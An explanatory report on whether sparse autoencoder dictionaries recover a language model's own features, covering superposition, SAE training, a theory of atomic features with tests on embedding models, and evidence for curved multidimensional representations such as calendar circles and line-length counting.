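# Do sparse dictionary features reveal a neural network's own units or the analyst's choice of basis?

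## What a sparse dictionary is, and three meanings of "the model's own features"

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions that researchers use to write a neural network's internal activity as a sum of a few of them at a time. They usually get it by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network, on recordings of that activity. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour through its internal parts. In language models, the networks behind chatbots, researchers have used SAEs to find directions that match descriptions as specific as "text in Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

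Researchers disagree about what these parts are. Some think they are the units the network itself computes with. Others think the network's real units are curved or many-dimensional shapes, which a dictionary splits into pieces. Still others think a dictionary is just one readable way among many to divide up the activity, and that the analyst's choices determine which one results. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "the network's own units".

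### Activations and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. We can think of an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry in the list. In some layers, each entry is the output of one artificial neuron.

The obvious way to read an activation is to look at what makes each neuron respond. This sometimes works in vision networks, where researchers have found neurons that detect curves, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

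Perhaps the neurons are the wrong axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two neurons each represent one property of the text. After a 45-degree rotation, each neuron responds to both properties, but the two properties' directions are still at right angles, and rotating back loses no information.

Some parts of a network have no special axes. One is the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads from and adds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using word embeddings, which also lack them. One could multiply the vector by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, and the network would behave identically with different coordinates. Anyone looking for units there therefore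 has to look for directions rather than individual coordinates.

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that these directions add together. If the activation is $x$, and the network has features with directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$ on this input, then

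$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

In the classic illustration from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two claims. Decomposability means that one can describe the activation using features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. Linearity means that each feature has a direction.

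The network's computation can still be nonlinear. Whether a text is in French may be a complicated function of the text, and only the step from that property to the activation has to consist of scaling and adding. The main argument for expecting this linear step is that a neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Elhage and colleagues also note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

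A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by using such overlapping directions. This causes interference, in which a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. Interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

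In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single number stores two features, the first as +1 and the second as −1, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. The first feature is read as the positive part of $h$ and the second as the positive part of $-h$. If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, this goes wrong only when both occur, which has probability $p^2$. At $p = 1\%$ that is one input in ten thousand, whereas storing only the first feature would give an error on one input in a hundred. The cut-off at zero is essential because a purely linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

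Small networks, at least, do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

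Elhage and colleagues write that superposition is the "ground truth" in that network, not just a useful interpretation after the fact. They could say so because they had put the five features into the data themselves. Nobody has a list of the true features for a language model, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

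The problem of recovering sparse parts from a smaller space is older than its use on neural networks. It entered neuroscience through research on the visual cortex, where simple cells respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for the origin of this behaviour in the statistics of natural images, and trained an algorithm to describe such images with few active elements at a time. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) studied codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. The elements of such a code overlap, so one image has many exact descriptions, and sparsity is needed to choose among them.

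Superposition poses the same problem, with an activation in place of the image. Elhage and colleagues had suggested either building networks without superposition or untangling ordinary ones afterwards with dictionary learning, the general name for finding such a code. Bricken and colleagues tried the first approach, even training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but gave it up because the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explained this with a small calculation. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each calling for a different next word. The average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$ if the neuron responds to one context and $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ if it responds to two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

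So they turned to dictionary learning, and deliberately chose a weak form of it, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), because stronger algorithms might recover structure from the activations that the network itself cannot read. An SAE has much the same form as a layer of a language model, so it is probably a better guide to what the network can access.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each of its $m$ latents:

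$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ is a pattern to match against $x$, the vector $b_{enc}$ shifts the thresholds, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and the columns together are the dictionary. A latent is one column together with the encoder row that determines when the latent switches on. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the columns whose latents are on, each scaled by how active its latent is, plus a constant.

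Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how this separates features in superposition. Let the encoder rows and decoder columns both be the three directions, and let the input be the first direction at strength 1. The encoder's weighted sums are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the two negative sums to zero, and the decoder returns the input exactly. Shi and colleagues also use this case to show a limit. If all three features occur at equal strength, the directions cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

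Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, and the analyst picks $\lambda$ to set the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the number of latents that are on, known as L0, but that count gives no gradient for training to follow, so the sum of strengths (the L1 norm) replaces it. The L1 penalty pushes strengths below their proper values. An SAE could also reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder columns, so Bricken and colleagues hold the columns at length 1.

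Instead of using the penalty, TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest strengths for each input and set the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at $k$, but it also forces every token to use the same number of latents. An extra loss term revives latents that have stopped switching on. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes several other variants, and the choice of variant can change which latents the SAE learns.

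Dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

The loss depends only on $x$, its reconstruction and the strengths of the latents, not on what the network does with $x$ afterwards.

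### Labels, and the difference between latents, features and concepts

A trained latent is a direction and a switching rule, without a name. To name it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 texts for each latent, and the examples for one latent were all about the Golden Gate Bridge. People cannot do this by hand for millions of latents, so a language model reads the texts and proposes a description. Researchers can test the description by having a model use it to predict how strongly the latent activates on unseen text.

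Labels made this way fit a latent best when it is strongly active. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens that activated the latent, 98% of those that activated it strongly, and 25% of those that barely activated it. Similarly, the Golden Gate latent activates weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. Nobody knows whether such weak responses are noise, a flaw in the dictionary, or a sign that the label is slightly off.

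Much of the literature uses "feature" for three different things, which this report calls latents, concepts and features. A latent is an element of the dictionary. A concept is a property as a person would describe it, such as "is in Arabic script". A feature is a unit of the network itself, if such units exist, and a given latent may match one well, badly or not at all. Leask and colleagues explicitly distinguish latents from features, while Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues call their latents features.

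"Feature" is hard to define, and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, properties that humans understand, would exclude chemical structure that a protein-folding network may rely on but nobody has a word for yet. They settle loosely on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular.

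Leask and colleagues define an ideal, or "canonical", set of units as one that is unique (there is no rival set), complete (it leaves out nothing the network represents) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Large dictionaries were appealing partly because researchers hoped they would converge on such a set, and a theorem about atomic features now supports that hope.

### What "the model's own" can mean

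Even a latent with an excellent label may or may not be the model's own, and the phrase covers at least three separate claims.

A unit can be the model's own in the sense that the activations determine it. Given a criterion, such as the sparsest accurate reconstruction, every good solution contains this unit, whatever dictionary size, penalty or random starting point the analyst picks. Statisticians would call such a unit identifiable, meaning it can be recovered in only one way, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why this standard is hard to meet. If reconstruction error is the only criterion, an analyst can mix an autoencoder's internal coordinates in any invertible way and undo the mixing in the decoder without changing the error. For example, separate coordinates for speech and music could become two blends of both.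 Sparsity rules out many of these mixtures, but a low loss does not prove that only one solution remains.

Another meaning is that the network's later computation uses the unit. Researchers test this by deleting the unit's contribution, or forcing it to a high value, and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. Being able to read a property off an activation proves little by itself, since Joshi and colleagues note that the network's computation need not depend on that property. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and they put identifying a direction and showing its causal role on different levels.

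In the third sense, a unit is the model's own if training this network produced it and the input text or the dictionary method would not have yielded it anyway. Text is already structured, and even a network with meaningless weights preserves some of that structure. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model and fitting a dictionary to the result. Many latents responded to single tokens such as "file" or "span", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. So a latent for the token "file" in the intact model is weak evidence that training built anything.

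An invented layer with two numbers shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the first number is above zero only on French text, the second is above zero only on computer code, and no text is both. Every activation then lies on one of two axes. A dictionary that must rebuild activations exactly, with one latent on at a time, has to use those two directions however many latents it has, so the activations fix both directions. If the next layer reads only the first number, the activations still fix the code direction, but deleting it doesn't change the output. If the next layer instead reads only the sum of the two numbers, it responds to the diagonal, "French or code". No activation lies along that diagonal, and no such dictionary would contain it.

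The evidence on the Arabic-script latent is mixed. When Bricken and colleagues deleted its contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse, which is good evidence that the model uses it. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, yielded a latent whose activity correlated with it at 0.91. But both models learned from the same dataset, so this agreement alone doesn't show whether the feature came from training or was already in the text. The activations may not uniquely determine the latent, since the same dictionary contained several others for Arabic script, one of which activated on the prefix "al-", exactly where the main latent failed to. The network plainly uses the direction, but another dictionary, just as accurate and sparse, might divide Arabic text differently.

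## The view that models have atomic features which large dictionaries recover

Some researchers think that a network has a definite list of features, and that a large enough dictionary, trained with the right settings, will recover them. On this view, dictionaries disagree mostly because they are too small or badly tuned.

### Early versions of the idea

*Toy Models of Superposition* loosely defines a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues also describe superposition as a network simulating a larger one. Together, these ideas suggest that a feature is a neuron in that larger, imaginary network, and so that there is a definite list of features to find. In their toy experiments the list exists before the network does, because the experimenters chose the features and, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*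 (2024) explains, gave each one a weight for its importance.

Anthropic's dictionaries of 2023 and 2024 gave this view some support. Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each of their three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of having its own latent once its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that switched on at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents, and their largest had about 12 million. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, and they concluded that the model has many more features than they had extracted.

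The same dictionaries also gave a reason to doubt that models have atomic features. A "San Francisco" latent in the 1-million dictionary became two latents in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one, a pattern called feature splitting. If a larger dictionary replaces broad latents with narrower ones instead of keeping them and adding others, there may be no final list of features. Templeton and colleagues were unsure whether "all the features" was the right way to frame the goal.

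### The postulate and the richness condition

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to reconcile splitting with a fixed list. They turn the linear representation hypothesis into an exact assumption and work out what follows. Let $f(x)$ be the vector that a model produces for a text $x$. They postulate that there are $M$ directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and a list of strengths $z(x)$, such that for every text

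$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The strengths are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any one text. The columns are the atomic directions and the strengths are the atomic features. $M$ can be far larger than the number of dimensions, while $K$ is small. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the active features might include tennis, each of the two players, a championship match and an event in England.

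The postulate also requires that the strengths can be recovered from the vector. Formally, there is a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The limit is $2K$ because the difference between two lists of at most $K$ strengths has at most $2K$ non-zero entries. If two different lists gave the same vector, $A$ would send their difference to zero, which the condition forbids. In the earlier example, the three directions 120 degrees apart meet the condition for $K = 1$, because no two of them lie on the same line, but fail it for $K = 2$, because equal amounts of all three sum to zero.

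This guarantees that each vector has only one description in the dictionary $A$, but a different dictionary might describe the same vectors equally well. To rule that out, Peng and colleagues require the features to be "rich", meaning that every group of $K$ atoms occurs together and their strengths vary freely. With $K = 2$, if we plot the strength of "tree" against the strength of "sidewalk" for texts where no other atom is active, the points must not all fit on a finite number of lines through the origin. If trees and sidewalks always came in equal strength, a single blended direction could serve for both, and we could not tell from the data that there were two atoms.

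The richness condition is an idealisation that real text can't meet. Any finite collection of texts gives finitely many points, which always fit on finitely many lines. The condition also requires every combination of $K$ atoms to occur, but some combinations are impossible, such as a text about John Coltrane that isn't about music.

### Why a smaller dictionary has to use more parts

Theorem 1 compares the atomic dictionary with any rival that also describes every vector exactly and also allows its strengths to be read back. Suppose the rival has $m$ directions and uses at most $k$ of them per text. Then, if the features are rich:

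- The rival cannot use fewer parts per text than the atomic dictionary, so $k \ge K$.
- If it has the same size and the same limit ($m = M$ and $k = K$), it is the atomic dictionary, possibly in a different order.
- If it is smaller ($m < M$), it must use at least $2K$ parts on some text.

Older uniqueness theorems covered only rivals of the same size and sparsity. The comparison with smaller dictionaries is the new part.

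The case $K = 2$ shows how the proof works. Since the strengths vary freely, texts about trees and sidewalks spread over a whole plane, which a rival with $k = 2$ has to cover using pairs of its own directions. A pair that spans a different plane meets this one in at most a line, and a finite number of lines cannot cover a plane, so some pair in the rival must span exactly the same plane. The same holds for trees and cars. The two planes meet in one line, the "tree" direction, and the rival's two pairs must share the direction along that line, so the rival contains "tree" too. To rule out smaller rivals, Peng and colleagues show that if $k < 2K$, each atom can be paired with a different direction in the rival, so the rival has at least $M$ directions.

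They give the example of a person with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. Inventing the word "sidewalktree" saves the person a word in the vocabulary and a word in each description. But one day the person sees a tree with no sidewalk, and needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe it as "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary is now as large as it would be with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing the tree without a sidewalk takes two words instead of one.

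The penalty can be much worse than doubling. For almost every choice of atomic directions in $d$ dimensions, Peng and colleagues prove that a rival with $m$ directions (where $d < m < M$) needs

$$k \ge 1 + (d-1)\frac{M-m}{M}$$

In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10% too small would need at least 309 parts on some text. The researchers proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions. They published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

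Theorem 1 doesn't cover a rival that is larger than the atomic dictionary and also uses more parts per text. Since nobody knows $M$ or $K$ for a real model, an analyst can't tell whether a given dictionary is such a rival.

### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries are smaller than $M$ and only approximate the vectors, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them directly. Theorem 2, the "recovery principle", does. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. Then there is a constant $C$ such that any nearly optimal dictionary of size $m$ recovers every atom with

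$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

An atom is recovered if the dictionary has a latent that points in almost the same direction and switches on for almost the same texts. The argument for recovery is that a dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms would have an error of at most about $T(m)$, so a nearly optimal dictionary can't have a much larger one. Missing an atom that is common compared with $T(m)$ would add more error than that allows. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and less common atoms are recovered too.

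The guarantee is weak. If the shares fall off as a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, it covers about $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ atoms for a dictionary of $m$ latents. For $\alpha = 2$ and 131,072 latents, that is around 360, times an unknown constant. The condition $\alpha > 1$ also excludes Zipf's law, for which $\alpha$ is 1, and Templeton and colleagues speculated that their frequency results reflect Zipf's law. In Peng and colleagues' simulations with 4,096 known atoms, SAEs recover a far larger share than the guarantee covers.

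Theorem 2 also assumes that each atom sometimes occurs without any other given atom. Hierarchies break this, because every text about a cat is also about a pet. Theorem 3 extends the result to families with one parent atom and two child atoms, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has separate latents that switch on with the parent and with each child, but it doesn't guarantee their directions. If the pet strength is $p$ and the cat strength is $c$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

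$$p\,a_{pet} + c\,a_{cat} = (p + \lambda c)\,a_{pet} + c\,(a_{cat} - \lambda a_{pet})$$

Both sides use two parts that switch on for the same texts, but the "cat" direction differs. Most concepts belong to some hierarchy, so this is a large exception to the claim that the vectors determine the dictionary. For example, boosting the "cat" latent to see how a network responds makes a different change depending on $\lambda$.

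Peng and colleagues also use hierarchies to explain feature splitting. Suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" are atoms, and a dictionary has only one latent for all three. The best choice is a blend, mostly "pet" with some "cat" and some "dog", which switches on for all pets. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent switches on for all pets and the broad latent seems to have split. With three, each atom can have its own latent, and the "pet" latent returns. Peng and colleagues call the blends "molecules". They think the cluster of latents for San Francisco landmarks in Claude 3 Sonnet consists of molecules that share an atom for the region.

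### Three tests on embedding models

The theory leads to three predictions:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents for whatever is common in both.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both parents and children.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector so that software can search for similar texts. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million embeddings, with sizes doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents and $k$ rising from 32 to 128.

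To test the first prediction, they counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles). Of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared activity over the corpus instead of directions, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%. For Gemini, the share matched by direction was lower at both size 512 (59%) and size 32,768 (48.5%). But the number of persistent latents rose from 303 at size 512 to 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768. In the larger dictionaries, the persistent latents tended to be the common ones, as the recovery principle implies.

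The matching threshold is loose. An equal blend of two atoms at right angles has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, so "pet plus cat" in a small dictionary would count as a match for "cat" in a large one. Peng and colleagues also used a stricter rule that excludes any latent with more than one candidate partner, which would rule out this match.

For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets not built from it. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match across each pair of collections, or 25% to 57% under the stricter rule. For the baseline, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, matches never exceeded 15% and had a median of 1%. This is good evidence that SAE directions depend less on the exact mix of text than PCA directions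 do. It is weaker evidence that they don't depend on the text at all, since only two of the ten pairs had no dataset in common.

For the third, they looked for latents that matched known categories: the first letter and first two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the ranks of biological classification. For each category they chose the best latent on one half of the data and scored it on the other half. Average scores at every level of each hierarchy were highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. As predicted, the best latent for words starting with "a" became worse at catching words starting with "ab" and then recovered. It caught 96% of them with 512 latents, 24% with 2,048 and 95% with 131,072.

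The dip in the "a" scores disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same $k$ as the largest ones. So in this case, the splitting probably came more from using too few latents per text than from the dictionary's size. This supports the view that splitting is a fixable flaw, but the result depends heavily on choosing the right $k$.

### How much the assumptions carry

The theorems assume that the dictionary's sparsity limit $k$ equals the atoms' limit $K$, which is unknown for real data. In the simulations, $k$ could be somewhat off, but setting it far too low sharply reduced how many latents persisted. In the real embeddings, changing $k$ altered the dictionary more than changing the random starting point did. At size 4,096, 87% of Gemini latents had a match in a dictionary trained from a different starting point, while 72% had a match in one trained with $k = 128$ instead of 32. The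 proof also assumes, as a simplification, that every text has exactly $K$ active atoms. One value of $K$ is unlikely to fit the whole corpus, which contained entries as short as the word "Cheddar" alongside passages of many sentences.

The evidence comes entirely from embedding models. An embedding is a model's final output, unlike the activations in a chatbot's inner layers, so researchers can't delete a latent and watch what changes in later layers. These tests therefore can't show that a network uses its atoms. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

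The theory also doesn't predict how many latents should persist, only that "many" should, because the constant $C$ is unknown. A persistence of 70% fits the theory, and 40% would have too. The results do count against the view that larger dictionaries only ever produce narrower latents, which Peng and colleagues set out to challenge.

The persistent latents could be regularities of text rather than atoms of the network. All the dictionaries for one model learned from the same corpus or parts of it, so a common topic or phrase will be in the training data at every dictionary size. Some latents in the largest Gemini dictionary clearly follow the corpus. One responds to the line on food labels about percent daily values and a 2,000-calorie diet, and another to a stock sentence giving the calorie breakdown of a food. Peng and colleagues varied the random starting point, the sparsity, the matching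 rule and the training text, but didn't run the shuffled-weights control that Bricken and colleagues used.

Peng and colleagues compared the two embedding models with each other. At a dictionary size of 131,072, about 11,000 Gemini latents (roughly 8%) had activity that correlated at 0.7 or more with that of a Nemotron latent, and about 27,000 (roughly 21%) did at 0.5 or more. The matching method may have missed some pairs. They suggest that any sparse description of the world is pushed towards the same concepts, and that atoms may belong to the world, or at least to human text, more than to any one model. This would explain why people can understand so many latents, but it would also mean that a list of atoms reveals less about what a particular network learned than the phrase "the model's own features" suggests.

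All of this assumes that an exact, sparse, linear code exists, which Peng and colleagues say they don't prove. They note that one could take the theorems' strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. The predictions held in tests, which supports the assumption indirectly, but other assumptions could lead to the same predictions.

The most direct challenge to the postulate comes from concepts that seem to lie along curves. The embeddings of the days of the year, for instance, form a loop. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce such shapes. They took the embeddings of all 366 dates, kept only the strengths of twelve latents related to months, and found that these alone reproduced the curved structure. The strengths of neighbouring months overlap, which is enough to make a loop even if the directions are unrelated. But they chose the twelve latents by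 inspection, and the loop could just as well be a single unit of the network that the dictionary has cut into twelve pieces.

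## The view that the model's units are curved or multidimensional, not single directions

Some researchers would treat the loop of dates as one unit of the network rather than twelve overlapping months. They agree with the atomic view that networks have units of their own, but think many of these units are circles, curves or surfaces. Each point on such a shape represents a different value of the concept, such as a particular day or colour.

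### When a shape counts as one unit

We can plot any two features together in a plane, so a two-dimensional picture doesn't show that there is a two-dimensional unit. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point in one or more dimensions to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

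- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The parts never occur together. An example might be dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or separate out a portion that needs fewer dimensions. On a circle, knowing the horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, and this holds for every rotation, so the parts are not independent. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so no stretch of the circle fits in one dimension.

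Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first measures how strongly $a$ and $b$ depend on each other, at the rotation where they depend least. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature has a high first score and a low second score. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle also score fairly well, because a narrow band can hold only two of them, or 29%. Good scores therefore don't show that the positions between the points mean anything.

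To find candidates, the researchers grouped SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the activations rebuilt from three groups formed circles, which showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in the right order. The researchers had picked out these groups by eye before the scores ranked them 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. They found few other interpretable shapes, and didn't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them. So the claim that many units have these shapes is much less secure than the claim that some do.

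### The days of the week

A network can represent a concept as a circle without using that circle well. Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 prompts about days of the week, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, even though it has circles for both days and months.

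They then tested whether Mistral and Llama used their circles. They fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a point on a unit circle, with day number $\alpha$ at

$$(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$$

To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced Monday's point in the plane with Thursday's and set every other dimension to its average over all the prompts, so that only the activation's position in the plane carried information about the day. They measured the effect by subtracting the new answer's logit (the score the model gives to a possible next token) from the original answer's. A negative result means that the model now favours the new answer over the original.

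In early layers, this swap worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58 with the directly fitted plane and −2.01 with the plane from the SAE latents. The SAE plane transferred better between layers. When the researchers applied each layer-8 plane at layer 6, the directly fitted plane produced almost no difference between the answers (0.029), while the SAE plane still gave −2.32.

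This is good evidence that the network can read the day from the plane, but weaker evidence that the circle is the unit, because the swaps cover only seven points. The researchers also tried 100 angles, at distances of up to twice the circle's radius from the centre, and Mistral's answer depended on the angle. But a network with seven separate directions in that plane that responded to the nearest one would behave in much the same way.

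The network also may not do its arithmetic on the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, a successor to one of the models above, which also represents months in a circle. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, then converts 14 to February, rather than stepping around a circle of twelve. For the addition it uses general-purpose features with periods of 2, 5 and 10, instead of the 12 that a circle of months would suggest. Engels and colleagues had called the calendar circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but in Llama 3.1 the circle looks more like a format for the input and the answer. This result doesn't favour single directions, because the model still computes with periodic features.

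### Counting the characters in a line

The best evidence that a network computes with a curve comes from the task of predicting line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. From a list of tokens without character counts, the model has to compute how many characters the line has so far, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks reliably at every width. A dictionary of 10 million latents contained ten that tracked the number of characters so far in the line, each active over its own range. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65.

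The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve. A linear readout of the count had an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so someone who ran only that test might have concluded that the network stores the count along one direction.

Deleting the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues used a text limited to 50 characters per line, with 42 already on the last line. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including the space and the full stop, so the line must break. They could change whether the model predicted a break by replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, even when they changed only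 the six dimensions.

They also found that the network stores the line's width on a second curve, and that certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, compare the two curves. The weights of such a head rotate the curves so that a count of $i$ lines up with a width slightly larger than $i$. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the network combines several heads, each with a different offset.

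A single direction would not allow this. In one dimension, a linear operation can only stretch or shift, and multiplying the count by the width gives a number that keeps growing, with no peak near the end of the line. The shape therefore contributes to the computation here, which the weekday swaps didn't show.

Gurnee and colleagues, however, describe the ten latents and the curve as two views of the same object. They think a long list of interactions between latents may also be a true description of what the heads compute, but a needlessly complicated one, and they call the extra complexity a "complexity tax". They consider the curve the better unit because it gives a simpler explanation, which is a weaker claim than saying that the network has curves and lacks atoms.

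T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* looks for the same structure in models with public weights. It describes SAE latents that respond most at one position in the line and less on either side. Automatically generated labels for these latents often missed their role in counting.

### Why a network would bend a simple quantity

Gurnee and colleagues explain the network's use of six dimensions for a count, which is a single number, as a compromise. If the network used one direction, each count would have to be far enough from its neighbours to stand out from noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1. If it used a separate perpendicular direction for every count, it would need 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps all the vectors about the same length and still separates neighbouring counts. In a simulation, the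 researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each one attract its nearest neighbours and repel the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a reason for curved units based on what the next layer can compute with weighted sums. If the network stores a number $z$ between 0 and 1 along a single direction, a weighted sum can only produce a multiple of $z$. If it also stores $z^2$ along another direction, a weighted sum can produce $z - z^2$, which detects middling values because it is largest at $z = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Adding $z^2$ turns the straight line into a curve, and each further power of $z$ bends the curve into another dimension.

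Modell and colleagues also give a general account of what shape a feature's representations should have. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. An atomic feature has one value, a hierarchy has values on a tree, and hue has values on a circle. They assume that similar values have similar representations and that no two values have the same representation. These assumptions imply that the representations have the same topology as the values, so hues should form a loop and years should form a curve with two ends.

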